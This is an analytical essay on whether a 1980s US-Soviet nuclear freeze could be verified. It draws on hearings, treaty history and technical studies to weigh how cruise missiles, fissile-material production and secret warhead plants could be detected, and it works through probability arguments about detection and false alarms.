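The 441 also included missiles that had "disappeared" from their bases, and the satellites had not shown whether these still existed. The Dutch government was about to decide whether to accept 48 American cruise missiles, and would refuse them if the Soviets had fewer than 378 SS-20s on 1 November. American officials suspected that Moscow had moved some missiles to influence the decision. They and their NATO allies said they would accept a reduction only if the Soviets destroyed the missiles openly.

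The INF Treaty reduced this uncertainty by making the Soviets declare their 356 undeployed intermediate-range missiles as well as the deployed ones. Inspectors could then check the declared sites and watch the missiles being destroyed, but they could not show that the declaration was complete. The treaty's critics soon cited the SS-23 as an example of this problem.

The treaty banned the SS-23, a shorter-range missile that could carry a nuclear, chemical or conventional warhead about 300 miles. In October 1989 Moscow declared that it had finished destroying its own SS-23s. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some too. According to the Roanoke Times (1990), the State Department had asked Moscow about the East German missiles after an East German news report, and Soviet officials replied that they had also sent SS-23s to Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. The Arms Control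 Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that Moscow transferred 72 in total, 24 to each country, two years before the treaty.

In *The SS-23 Issue*, Henry Hyde (1990) told his colleagues in Congress that the "belated discovery" illustrated the verification problems future agreements would face. Moscow had a possible legal defence. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that only the United States and the Soviet Union had obligations under the treaty, and that the East European governments later chose to destroy their missiles, outside its inspection system. Still, the Soviets had not disclosed 72 missiles of a type they had just agreed to eliminate.

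Votkinsk had assembled the SS-23, but the American inspectors there could not have caught the transfer because the missiles had left about three years before the inspectors arrived. Seventy-two short-range missiles would not have changed the nuclear balance, so the case does not refute Arkin's claim about militarily significant production. It does show that dozens of missiles could sit in three countries for years before a news report prompted the American government to raise the matter. The gate inspections also did not test Arkin's claim about secret factories, because the inspectors could watch only a plant that the other side had declared.

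### Cruise missiles and other dual-capable systems

Cruise missiles fly like small pilotless aircraft, and many are only about half a metre across. An inspector at a factory gate could ignore anything less than a metre wide when looking for Pershing stages, but would have to check far more vehicles when looking for cruise missiles, and could not rule out that the factory was shipping them in sections.

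The bigger problem was that both countries wanted to keep making conventional weapons. Paine and Karas admitted in the Federation of American Scientists' model that producing and supporting dual-capable systems was "intimately connected" to producing and supporting conventional ones. They concluded that it was not politically feasible, for the time being, to stop replacing and modernising dual-capable systems completely. The factories would therefore stay open, and an analyst who saw a missile or fighter leave would have to work out whether it was for nuclear use. Dewey argued that small and dual-capable systems were harder to identify, which made cheating easier.

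William Hyland of the Carnegie Endowment noticed that the freeze movement paid little attention to this. He told the March 1983 hearing that American F-15 and F-16 fighters were "hardly ever mentioned". He thought the movement needed a simple and comprehensive proposal to win public support, but each category the proposal covered was more complicated than it looked.

Supporters had suggested three remedies. One was to make nuclear and conventional versions look different, as SALT II had done for some bombers. This method works best when the visible difference also limits what an aircraft can do. If the only difference is a fin or a painted mark, a mechanic can remove it. According to the National Academies, some analysts who had defended SALT doubted that the method would work for tactical aircraft or cruise missiles. A cruise missile's warhead is inside, so the nuclear and conventional versions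 can look the same.

Another remedy was to allow new dual-capable systems only as one-for-one replacements. This limits the total without requiring anyone to tell the nuclear and conventional versions apart. But it brings back the quota problem at every factory involved, and the other side also has to see each old weapon destroyed, as NATO insisted for the missing SS-20s. The count might be good enough for aircraft, which are large and operate from known airfields, but probably not for missiles that fit in a lorry, unless there were inspectors at the factory gates. A replacement could also be a better weapon than the original, which the Federation of American Scientists' model would have allowed.

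The last option was to leave the vehicles out and freeze only the warheads. Factories could then make as many aircraft and cruise missiles as they liked, but the extra ones would have no nuclear weapons to carry. This option depended entirely on the check on warhead production, in which the administration had the least confidence. It also left countries free to move existing warheads to new vehicles. Paine and Karas pointed out that the United States could take the warheads from the B-61 bombs its aircraft carried and put them on sea-launched cruise missiles, turning short-range bombs into long-range missiles without making any new warheads. They wanted "exchange rates" for such moves, so that a navy gaining cruise missiles would have to retire an equivalent force, such as a squadron of attack planes.

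A blunter proposal for ships was to ban long-range conventional cruise missiles from any vessel without a nuclear role. Observers would not have had to tell the nuclear and conventional versions apart on those vessels, because both would have been banned. Navies that wanted the conventional missile for ordinary warfare could not have carried it on them.

The US Navy wanted the nuclear sea-launched cruise missile, and by the late 1980s its senior officers were arguing that limits on it could not be verified. Robin Myers, a Navy lieutenant, set out their reasons in a thesis, *Political and Technical Verification Issues of Limitations on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1989). The officers argued that the missile was too small for anyone to estimate the Soviet stock with confidence, that nobody could tell a nuclear one from a conventional one, and that the Soviets might secretly convert one into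 the other. Myers disagreed, having reviewed inspections, gate monitoring, tags, seals and radiation detectors and found no technological barrier to adequate verification. Myers advised the Navy to defend the missile on its military usefulness instead, since deciding whether an agreement was verifiable was a political judgment.

The claim that nobody could tell the versions apart was soon tested in practice. Paine's 1983 outline had suggested checking ships for nuclear weapons with portable detectors. In July 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had earlier set up the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, tried this on the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea. The ship carried a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launch tubes. American scientists placed a detector on the outside of the tube and recorded gamma rays at energies characteristic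 of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A Soviet team detected neutrons from the warhead with equipment on a helicopter tens of metres away.

So a detector could identify a nuclear warhead through the wall of a launcher, at least when the owner cooperated. The Soviets had told the Americans where the warhead was and had not tried to hide it. Heavy shielding could have weakened the signal, though an inspector with the right to examine the launcher might have noticed the shielding. The US Navy would also have had to let Soviet scientists use such detectors on its ships, but its policy was to neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons.

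The experiment answered the Navy's point about telling the versions apart much better than its point about conversion. An empty reading shows only that a missile has no nuclear warhead on the day of the inspection. If the missile can accept one, a crew might fit it the following week, so the inspectors would also need to know where the spare warheads were.

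## Checking warhead manufacture and the material for it

Supporters of the freeze relied on a ban on new warheads to cover the gaps in their other checks, particularly those on cruise missiles. They had a strong case that the United States could detect large-scale plutonium production. Their case was weaker for enriched uranium, and weaker still for the workshops that turn either material into warheads.

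### From uranium ore to a warhead

Every nuclear weapon, including a hydrogen bomb, contains at least a few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Albright, Levi and von Hippel, 1985) made the fullest technical case for ending production of both materials, called a fissile cutoff.

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A practical weapon needs at least 20 percent, and American weapons use more than 90 percent. Enrichment plants raise the share in several ways. Gaseous diffusion plants push a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Centrifuge plants spin the gas in fast cylinders. Laser plants, which were still experimental in the 1980s, use light that uranium-235 atoms absorb and heavier uranium atoms do not, and an electric field then pulls the uranium-235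 out.

In reactors, neutrons convert uranium-238, the common isotope, into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the highly radioactive waste in the used fuel. Technicians shape the plutonium or enriched uranium into components, and an assembly plant joins these to the rest of the warhead.

| Step | What an outsider could see | What an outsider could miss |
|---|---|---|
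| Mining and milling | Mines, mills and large flows of uranium | Uranium stored before the freeze |
| Reactors making plutonium | Waste heat, cooling ponds and towers | Misuse of a civil reactor, without inspectors |
| Reprocessing | Krypton gas, fuel ponds | Where a given release of krypton came from |
| Gaseous diffusion | Huge buildings and power lines | How much the plant produced |
| Centrifuges and lasers | Very little | The whole plant |
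| Shaping and assembly | Fences, bunkers and transport at known plants | Work indoors, and small secret workshops |

### Why plutonium was hard to hide

Frank von Hippel told the Federation of American Scientists hearing in March 1983 that the United States had about 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and 80 tonnes of plutonium, inside and outside warheads. He argued that any secret programme large enough to add much to those stocks would be too large to conceal.

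In 1985 he and his co-authors proposed a standard for verification, which was to detect, within a few years, any cheating that increased a stockpile by more than 1 percent a year. By their estimates of the American stocks, 1 percent was about one tonne of plutonium or five tonnes of highly enriched uranium. At 5 kilograms a weapon, a tonne of plutonium is enough for 200 warheads, so their standard accepted that cheating of up to about 200 warheads a year might go undetected.

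Reactors producing a tonne of plutonium a year would give off about three million kilowatts of waste heat, as much as an American city of 300,000 people. Two of the production reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina gave off that much. Aerial infrared images showed their hot water flowing away in streams 100 metres wide, and Albright and colleagues expected that satellites could take similar ones. The physicist Anthony Fainberg, who testified alongside von Hippel, thought that a violation large enough to change the balance of power over ten years would take about as many secret reactors as the Soviet Union had in its entire civil power programme.

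In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, wrote that steam from cooling towers would give away the first plutonium plant, especially in winter. He urged the government to build it beside Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals, whose water could cool the reactors without towers. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Oleg Bukharin's article in a CIA journal, quotes the letter. The Soviets also built secret facilities inside a mountain at another plutonium centre. American intelligence had nevertheless identified every Soviet centre for producing fissile material by 1965. This is good evidence that satellites and other sources could find large complexes, but each of these had a closed city attached to it, and a smaller secret plant might not have one.

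Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, an unreactive radioactive gas that spreads evenly through the atmosphere. Scientists can measure the world total and subtract the releases from bomb tests and other countries' plants. Albright and colleagues found that the remainder, attributable to the Soviet Union, was about as large as the American release, and concluded that the two countries' plutonium stocks were roughly comparable. But the method measures a total accumulated over decades, so it would be slow to reveal a new plant and could not locate it.

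A government could also take plutonium from its civil power stations. To make weapons-grade plutonium in the usual American type of reactor, operators would have to shut it down about every two weeks to change the fuel, and Fainberg thought satellites might detect the shutdowns. About half of Soviet nuclear capacity was in reactors that could be refueled while running. Making weapons material in these would take roughly 20 times the normal amount of fuel, which inspectors could easily spot but a satellite probably could not. The Soviets would therefore have had to accept more inspection than the Americans. Von Hippel thought this might appeal to hawkish senators, because it would put inspectors into Soviet plants that could easily switch to weapons work. In March 1985, however, when Moscow agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its power reactors, it offered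 the type that had to be shut down for refueling.

Where inspectors did get in, their job would have been easier than usual. The agency's system was designed to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about enough for one bomb. A significant violation of the cutoff would have required the Soviets to divert about 15 percent of the fissile material passing through their power system, and Albright and colleagues expected inspectors to be able to detect a diversion of less than 1 percent.

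### Hidden enrichment

Fainberg said that nobody could secretly build a diffusion plant, because it was so large and used so much power. A centrifuge plant was about a tenth the size and used about a tenth of the power. He tended to think that analysts would eventually find a secret one, but wanted someone to study the question. He was more worried about laser plants, which might be ready in five to fifteen years and would be even smaller. The chairman, Alton Frye, asked whether the only answer was to stop the technology before it was developed. Fainberg called that "absolutely impossible", since too many countries were working on it.

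Albright and colleagues conceded that satellite photographs alone might not identify a centrifuge plant. But producing five tonnes of weapons uranium a year would take about 100,000 centrifuges, and they expected American intelligence as a whole to notice so many being made and installed.

American intelligence had already missed an effort of this kind. The Soviets started a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk, in the Urals, in 1957, and an industrial plant was running there by 1964. That year, an American intelligence estimate judged significant centrifuge production unlikely because the Soviets had so much diffusion capacity. American experience may have encouraged the mistake. The Manhattan Project had given up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation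 risk*. When an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet machines went home and patented the design, Moscow kept quiet rather than reveal its interest. The chief Soviet centrifuge designer of the 1950s later said the secret had lasted more than 30 years.

The Americans knew about the Novouralsk site but failed to see what was inside, which inspectors under a cutoff could have checked. But the case is a problem for the argument about 100,000 centrifuges, because somebody had to manufacture and install the machines at Novouralsk too, and American intelligence did not notice.

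Drell, Callan and colleagues (1993), in *Verification of Dismantlement of Nuclear Warheads and Controls on Nuclear Materials*, a JASON study from 1992, calculated how small a secret plant could be. They considered a cheat who wanted two tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for 100 warheads, and measured the work of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU:

- Starting from natural uranium, the job takes about 450,000 SWU a year.
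- Starting from uranium already enriched to 20 percent, it takes only about 20,000.
- A diffusion plant doing 20,000 SWU a year would use 6 megawatts of electricity. A centrifuge plant would use 0.6 megawatts and fit inside an ordinary factory, and a laser plant would use only about a third as much power as the centrifuges.

They knew of no sign of a centrifuge or laser plant that a distant sensor could detect, barring an accidental leak. A cheat who started from natural uranium would need more power for the centrifuges, about 13.5 megawatts, but that is still not unusual for a factory. Inspectors therefore had good reason to track partly enriched uranium as well as weapons-grade uranium.

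Fainberg proposed dealing with laser plants by controlling the uranium going into them. Making a tonne of plutonium or five tonnes of weapons uranium a year takes roughly 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium, and inspectors at the mills might notice if that much went missing. But Albright and colleagues admitted that a government could hide a stock before the cutoff began, perhaps containing as much as 100 tonnes of uranium-235. If the stock were all natural uranium, it would weigh about 14,000 tonnes, enough to supply a secret plant with 1,000 tonnes a year for 14 years.

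Submarine fuel was another gap. The US Navy fuelled its reactors with weapons-grade uranium and took about five tonnes of uranium-235 a year, as much as the whole violation inspectors were supposed to detect. Neither the US nor the Soviet navy was likely to let inspectors into its ships or fuel factories. Albright and colleagues suggested giving each navy an agreed allowance from an inspected plant and requiring it to hand in an equivalent amount of used fuel within a set time. A navy could still have delayed its returns, but it could not have kept diverting fuel year after year.

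Drell and colleagues recommended challenge inspections of suspicious buildings. Fissile material leaves tiny particles behind, and laboratories can detect them even if the inspectors see very little of the building. A government might abuse these inspections to learn other secrets, such as the radar-absorbing materials in an American bomber factory, so the study proposed setting a yearly quota of challenges and having a third party do the analysis. Challenge inspections would probably have worked well once somebody suspected the right building, but a centrifuge plant's appearance would not make anyone suspect it.

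### Making new warheads from old material

William Hyland of the Carnegie Endowment asked how much the Soviets could produce while the two governments were still negotiating a cutoff. Fainberg thought the technical side would take about a year, and that the Soviets might make a few tonnes of plutonium in that time. At roughly 5 kilograms a weapon, two tonnes would be enough for 400 weapons.

Von Hippel thought that was too low and said each side could make enough material for about 1,000 warheads in a year. At 5 kilograms each, 1,000 warheads would need five tonnes of plutonium, so he was presumably including uranium or assuming less plutonium per warhead. He said the increase could be on the order of 10 percent, which seems high, since that many warheads would have been only 4 percent of a stockpile of 25,000.

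Hyland concluded that negotiating a freeze would give both sides a reason to stockpile material before it took effect. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, suggested a moratorium during the talks to prevent this. But a moratorium would have had to begin before most of the inspections were in place, and Hyland had just pointed out how much a government could gain by cheating in that year.

Even a perfect cutoff would have left existing material available for new warheads. Stone asked why the Soviets would violate a cutoff when they could use spare stocks, or dismantle old bombs and use the material in a larger number of more efficient ones. Fainberg agreed that this was possible, but doubted that they could double their number of warheads this way. Some old plutonium might also have built up unwanted isotopes, in which case they would have to reopen a reprocessing plant to remove them.

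Designers would not have needed to save much material per weapon to get the 10 percent increase that Stone asked about. Suppose a country has 80 tonnes of plutonium in 16,000 weapons, or 5 kilograms in each. Reducing the average to about 4.5 kilograms would give it 10 percent more weapons, and reducing it to 4 kilograms would give it 20,000 in total. A ban on nuclear tests would have made these reductions harder by limiting designers to weapons they had already tested or were willing to trust untested.

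Von Hippel accepted the point and called the cutoff "a very loose limit" that would matter over a decade or so. In its defense, he noted that President Eisenhower had proposed a cutoff in 1956, when the stocks were about a tenth of their 1983 size. Von Hippel thought that if the Soviets had agreed, neither side would have gone as far in putting multiple warheads on its missiles. The argument is sound, but it applies less well to the 1980s, because by then each side had enough material for almost anything it wanted to build.

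Fainberg wanted to deal with the stocks directly. Inspectors could measure them and return every year to confirm that nothing was missing, but measuring 80 tonnes of plutonium even to within 20 or 30 percent would take a long time and expose many people to radiation. He preferred that each side hand over a large share of its material every year, to be stored under international control and eventually used as reactor fuel. That would have been disarmament. Under a freeze, both governments would keep their stocks, so the United States would also have to check that the Soviets were not making them into warheads.

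### Mothballing the warhead plants

The Federation of American Scientists had proposed a way to do this in its September 1982 model. Each country would put its main warhead plants into caretaker status, meaning that it would keep them in repair but idle. On the American side, the plan named three:

- Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the "primary", the fission stage that sets off a hydrogen bomb.
- The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made parts for the "secondary", the stage containing the fusion fuel.
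- Pantex, near Amarillo, Texas, assembled the finished weapons.

The federation estimated that either country would need at least two or three years to build secret replacements for the closed plants. During that time, the two governments could negotiate inspections of all their nuclear facilities and stocks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Closing the plants would therefore have been a temporary measure, and the plan did not rely on satellites to verify a warhead ban indefinitely.

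The federation did not explain how it arrived at two or three years. The estimate is plausible for plants as large as the ones that had closed. A country that wanted 100 warheads a year would need much smaller plants, and it could start building them before the freeze took effect. It would also have idle workers who were already trained.

According to the model, American intelligence had "no doubt" identified the equivalent Soviet plants. This was largely right. Bukharin writes that by 1965 the Americans had correctly identified the assembly plants at Lesnoy and Trekhgorny and a component factory at Zarechny. They had known about Lesnoy since 1959 but learned what it was for only later. It is unclear whether the CIA knew in the 1960s about the factories in Moscow and other cities that made the non-nuclear parts. The Americans were better at finding closed cities surrounded by double fences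 than at noticing ordinary-looking factories.

A secret warhead workshop would look ordinary. A reactor gives off heat and a reprocessing plant releases krypton, but a workshop that shapes a few hundred kilograms of metal a year does neither. Plutonium emits some radiation, but thick walls can block it. Drell and colleagues thought satellites might one day detect solvents escaping from a fabrication plant, though this still needed research. They judged that national technical means were inadequate by themselves for monitoring either fissile material production or warhead dismantlement, and that a disciplined government could make both material and weapons without those sensors detecting it. But they added that real governments make mistakes, and that a sizable operation would probably leave some trace.

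Steven Baker, an arms control specialist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Observer in May 1982 that secret warhead production could open a loophole "big enough to drive a nuclear war through". The campaign's analysts answered that completely closing Pantex and the equivalent Soviet plants would simplify monitoring. That was true of the known plants, but Baker was talking about undeclared ones.

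A permanent shutdown would also have conflicted with the freeze's rules, which let each side repair its weapons. Drell and colleagues pointed out that a country that keeps nuclear weapons needs somewhere to work on them. They proposed allowing one declared manufacturing plant, separate from any plant that took warheads apart. Inspectors would tag every permitted new warhead and visit the plant when it held no fissile material, to confirm that nobody was accumulating weapons there.

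### The missing starting count

At the September 1982 hearing, Carl Duckett, the former CIA science chief, told Randall Forsberg that establishing the initial inventory might be one of the most critical problems in a ban on warhead production. As far as he knew, the United States did not clearly understand how much material the Soviets had. If inspectors later found 500 warheads in a bunker, they would need a starting count to tell whether the warheads were new.

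The Soviets kept production figures secret even from their own staff. Mikhail Gladyshev, who had run a plutonium workshop at the Urals complex, recalled that his workers sent off boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much was inside. When he became chief engineer, only the plant's director knew the production plans. A defector could therefore have told the Americans that a plant existed without knowing how much it had made.

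The American government did not publish its own totals either. In *The U.S. Nuclear Stockpile*, Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig (1982) had to piece together the composition of the American stockpile from open sources. Albright and colleagues could use krypton to roughly estimate the Soviet Union's plutonium, but they said public information gave "no clues" to how much weapons uranium it had.

In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. That was 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. Mikhailov also disclosed that Russia had far more highly enriched uranium than expected.

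| | Outside estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads | 20,000–30,000 (Fainberg, 1983) | 45,000 at the 1986 peak (Mikhailov, 1993) |
| Highly enriched uranium | 500–900 tonnes (JASON study, 1992) | More than 1,200 tonnes (Mikhailov, 1993) |

Fainberg spoke three years before the peak, so some of the difference in warheads is due to growth rather than error. Mikhailov's total may also be too high, since the Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the peak at over 40,700. But outside estimates were still low after the peak. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* reports that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was using a range of 25,000 to 30,000 in December 1991, while the Carnegie Endowment puts the 1990 stockpile at 33,500.

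The error in the uranium estimate was more serious. The disclosed stock was at least 300 tonnes above the top of the range that Drell and colleagues had reported months earlier. At their figure of 20 kilograms a warhead, that is enough for 15,000 warheads. A cheat producing five tonnes a year, the amount that von Hippel and his co-authors considered significant, would need 60 years to make that much. In 1992 the United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian uranium, apparently believing that this was most of the supply.

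Supporters of the freeze could fairly answer that deterrence had worked even though the Soviets had thousands more warheads than Americans thought. A reactor's shutdown can also be confirmed without knowing what the reactor made in earlier years. But the disclosures undermined the idea of measuring violations as a percentage of the stockpile, because the errors in American estimates were much larger than the 1 percent a year that supporters hoped to detect. American analysts would have had no good way to tell if the Soviets had left several thousand warheads or a few hundred tonnes of uranium off their declaration.

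### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Drell and colleagues described ways to reconstruct a country's past production with its cooperation. Neutrons inside a reactor slowly turn some of the nickel in its metal parts into radioactive forms that last for a century or more. By measuring these, inspectors can estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made to within about 10 percent, which would expose a badly falsified logbook. But if the Soviet military stock was about 120 tonnes, as unclassified estimates suggested, a 10 percent error would be 12 tonnes, enough for 2,400 warheads at 5 kilograms each. For uranium, inspectors could analyse the waste from the enrichment plants, but this method is less precise because natural uranium varies from one deposit to another.

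Counting warheads raises a different problem, because no government wants foreign inspectors to learn how its weapons work. A radiation detector can detect uranium or plutonium in a sealed container, as American scientists had shown on the cruiser Slava, but a cheat with enough time could put a fake source inside. The study suggested grouping several types of warhead into a batch and declaring only the total amount of material in it. The inspectors would choose a batch, watch the warheads go into an empty building they had already searched, and measure what came out. They would confirm that the batch was genuine without learning how much plutonium any one design contained.

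Random checks would discourage governments from declaring fake warheads. If 7 percent of the declared warheads were fake, ten checks would have about an even chance of finding one. None of this would help find warheads that a government never declared. The study said that finding those would be "to some degree a matter of chance", and that the main hope was defectors, whistleblowers and contacts between Russian and American scientists.

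Treaties have not gone nearly this far. START let each side make ten inspections a year to check that a chosen missile carried no more warheads than the treaty allowed. Its successor, New START, also let inspectors count warheads on deployed missiles, but those inspections stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. No treaty has let the United States or Russia count the other's stored warheads or confirm that the other had taken a warhead apart.

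## Judging whether a total ban is easier to check than a partial one

Supporters of the freeze argued that the United States did not have to find the hidden warhead workshop if it could catch the same cheat somewhere else. A government that wanted more usable weapons would also need missiles and material for the warheads, and a comprehensive freeze would ban those too.

In *A Heritage Roundtable* (Scoville, Allen and colleagues, 1982), a debate on the proposal, Herbert Scoville, the president of the Arms Control Association, said that a freeze that "stops everything where it is today" was much easier to verify than a ceiling that let some programmes continue. Senator Edward Kennedy told the Foreign Relations Committee much the same thing. According to the National Academies, supporters expected a "synergistic effect", in which the separate bans reinforced one another and made the whole freeze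 easier to verify than its parts. They did not expect this of most partial freezes. If factories could still make battlefield weapons, for instance, the whole warhead production chain would keep running, and analysts would have to work out what each warhead was for.

Christopher Paine gave the fullest version of this argument at the Federation of American Scientists hearing in March 1983. He started with a ban on deployment, because Americans most feared deployed weapons. If that ban covered only numbers, the Soviets could still improve their missiles, so he added a ban on testing. Soviet factories could still stockpile missiles for a breakout, so he added a ban on production. The production ban would also support the testing ban, because the Soviets were unlikely to produce a missile they had not tested. A cheat would face what Paine called "serial requirements", and each one would give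 the Americans another chance to notice. He concluded that the overall chance of detection could be as high as under a limited agreement, or higher, even if confidence in some provisions was only moderate.

### Counting clauses or counting steps

The Heritage Foundation, by contrast, argued that a freeze would be even harder to verify than a limited agreement, because the United States would have to monitor every aspect of nuclear testing, development and deployment. The Reagan administration likewise objected that many of a freeze's provisions would be much harder to check than those of SALT II. Arms controllers who had defended SALT objected mainly to the clauses on warhead fabrication and on small and dual-capable systems.

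Some officials thought it was a mistake to seek such ambitious limits. In a note to its director and deputy director, the CIA (1985) asked why anyone would want constraints "so sweeping (or detailed)" that they required on-site inspection in a country as secretive as the Soviet Union.

Heritage counted clauses because any new clause might be impossible for the United States to check. Paine estimated the chance of catching a government that tried to add weapons, and another ban can hardly lower that chance. SALT II let both countries make as many warheads as they liked, so making more was not a violation. A freeze would have banned it, and even a 20 percent chance of detecting a secret workshop would have been an improvement on SALT II.

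But a clause that is hard to check still has a disadvantage, because the United States would have closed its own warhead plants. Whether that was worthwhile depended on how likely the United States was to detect Soviet cheating by checking the other clauses.

### Multiplying the chances of escape

At the March 1983 hearing, William Hyland asked the physicist Anthony Fainberg whether a fissile cutoff was vital to a freeze. Fainberg didn't think so, and called it a backup. He gave the example of analysts who could verify deployment and the cutoff with 95 percent confidence each. A cheat would then have a 5 percent chance of escaping each check and a 0.25 percent chance, or one in 400, of escaping both.

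Those confidence levels were only an illustration, and nobody expected close to 95 percent for a secret warhead workshop. Paine's argument can work with much lower levels. Suppose a cheat has to make fissile material, turn it into warheads, build missiles and deploy them, and that analysts have a 30 percent chance of detecting each step, which American officials would have called "low confidence". The chance of missing all four steps is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, so the chance of detecting at least one is about 76 percent.

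The calculation assumes that the cheat has to take every step, which is sometimes true. Fainberg thought that the Soviets might be able to build and even run a secret reprocessing plant without detection, but that the plant would be useless without used reactor fuel, and reactors are hard to hide. The strong check on reactors therefore makes up for the weak one on reprocessing.

Both countries had large stocks of fissile material and could also take apart old warheads, so a cheat could avoid the cutoff altogether by using old material. In Fainberg's example, this would raise the chance of escaping detection from 0.25 percent back to 5 percent. A cheat could also skip deployment by storing the extra missiles in a warehouse, as the Soviets did with their spare SS-20s.

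The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently. A well-hidden site can defeat several sensors at once, and a government that keeps one step secret is probably good at keeping the others secret. American intelligence failed to notice the centrifuges at Novouralsk when the Soviets made them, installed them or ran them.

Suppose that half of all potential cheats are careful, with a 10 percent chance of detection at each step, and half are careless, with a 50 percent chance. The average is still 30 percent per step, but the chance of catching a cheat somewhere in the four steps drops from 76 percent to 64 percent. For careful governments, which probably know that they are careful, the chance is only 34 percent.

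| Assumption, with an average 30 percent chance of detecting each step | Chance of catching the cheat |
|---|---|
| Four necessary steps, independent checks | 76 percent |
| Old fissile material lets the cheat skip one step | 66 percent |
| The cheat also stores the missiles instead of deploying them | 51 percent |
| Four steps, but half of cheats are careful and half careless | 64 percent |
| Four steps, and whatever defeats one check defeats them all | 30 percent |

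Links between the steps can also help the verifier. A defector from a warhead workshop might know where the metal came from. Two clues that are each too weak to justify an accusation might be convincing together. This is probably the better reading of the "synergistic effect", but the effect is hard to quantify.

The argument is strongest for new types of weapon. A new missile needs a long series of flight tests, then a production line, then trained crews and bases, and existing stocks can't substitute for the tests. Making extra copies of an existing warhead from old material and keeping them in a bunker involves very little activity that analysts could see. Paine told the hearing that 75 to 80 percent of the arms race was by then in capability and perhaps only 20 percent in numbers. If he was right, his argument was strongest for the larger part of the arms race, though it was weakest against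 the secret warhead stockpile that opponents kept bringing up.

### More sensors, more false alarms

Each additional check can also raise a false alarm. Suppose analysts watch four channels, and each has a 5 percent chance of producing a false alarm in a given year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent a year. Over five years it is 64 percent, so a Soviet Union that complied with the freeze would probably still have faced at least one accusation.

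SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that verification must both deter violations and build confidence in a treaty, and that these aims can conflict. A system designed to guarantee detection will "see too much" and become overloaded with ambiguities and suspicions.

The chance that an alarm reflects real cheating depends on how likely cheating was to begin with. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the Soviets are cheating in a given year. At least one of the four channels raises an alarm 76 percent of the time if they are cheating and 19 percent of the time if they are not. When an alarm comes, the chance that they are cheating is 0.1 × 0.76 divided by (0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.19), or about 31 percent, so more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

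The United States could have waited until two channels agreed before accusing anyone. The chance of a false alarm in a year would then have fallen from 19 percent to 1.4 percent, and an accusation would have been right about 73 percent of the time. But the chance of catching a real cheat in that year would have fallen from 76 percent to 35 percent. Supporters who wanted the higher detection rate therefore had to accept more false alarms.

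American officials wanted verification systems that gave unambiguous evidence. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used a simple model to argue that this could be the wrong goal, because a system that gives more ambiguous evidence may still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

Waiting for two channels to agree helps only if their errors have different causes. In the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, a second station using the Nevada formula would have made the same mistake as the first and seemed to confirm the violation.

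A total ban would have prevented disputes over yields, but analysts would have had to look harder at legal activities that resemble banned ones, such as mine blasts, space launches and work at civil nuclear plants.

### Where Warnke agreed with the supporters

Paul Warnke wanted a freeze and had negotiated with the Soviets, but he only partly accepted the argument that a total ban is easier to check. He told the Federation of American Scientists hearing in September 1982 that a more comprehensive ban was "to some extent" easier to verify. For example, he said that a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear explosions raised many more questions than a limit of zero.

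He thought the same of missile flight tests. Engineers usually test a new submarine missile from a site on land first. If a treaty banned only the testing of land-based intercontinental missiles, the Soviets could claim that a suspicious launch was a submarine missile test, and analysts could not be sure it wasn't. A ban on all flight tests would remove that excuse.

He did not accept the claim "without reservation", because checking production would require inspectors to visit each known plant at least once. He was hopeful that Moscow would declare its main plants, because in his experience, once the Soviets had crossed "a particular river" in negotiations, they accepted what logically followed.

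His distinction holds up well. American sensors could already detect a missile flight and usually an underground explosion, but it was hard to decide whether the test was legal. A total ban removes that difficulty by making all such tests illegal. A secret factory is hard to detect in the first place, and banning it doesn't make it easier to find.

### Hyland's question about the exceptions

Even for flights and explosions, the argument holds only if the ban is total, and no version of the freeze was quite total. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg wanted a complete freeze partly because it would be easier to verify, but she would also have let some facilities keep operating under special safeguards so that both sides could deal with ageing weapons.

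At the March 1983 hearing, Hyland asked Paine what his outline would permit. Paine said that the two sides would negotiate any replacement of missiles and bombers over the long term. He said the outline would permit new nuclear submarines if the number of missile tubes did not rise. He did not advocate a new strategic bomber, but he would accept one as a compromise. He would also allow a new single-warhead missile to replace one with several warheads if both sides agreed. Hyland then asked why he called it a freeze.

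Paine answered that his proposal would stop every current weapons program except the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. He and Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, thought the real difference from SALT was the starting presumption. SALT let everything continue except what was easiest to control, while a freeze would stop everything except what the two governments insisted on keeping. Stone did not think the treaty had to be completely comprehensive "to satisfy everyone in Wyoming and Oshkosh", as long as the negotiators had honestly tried.

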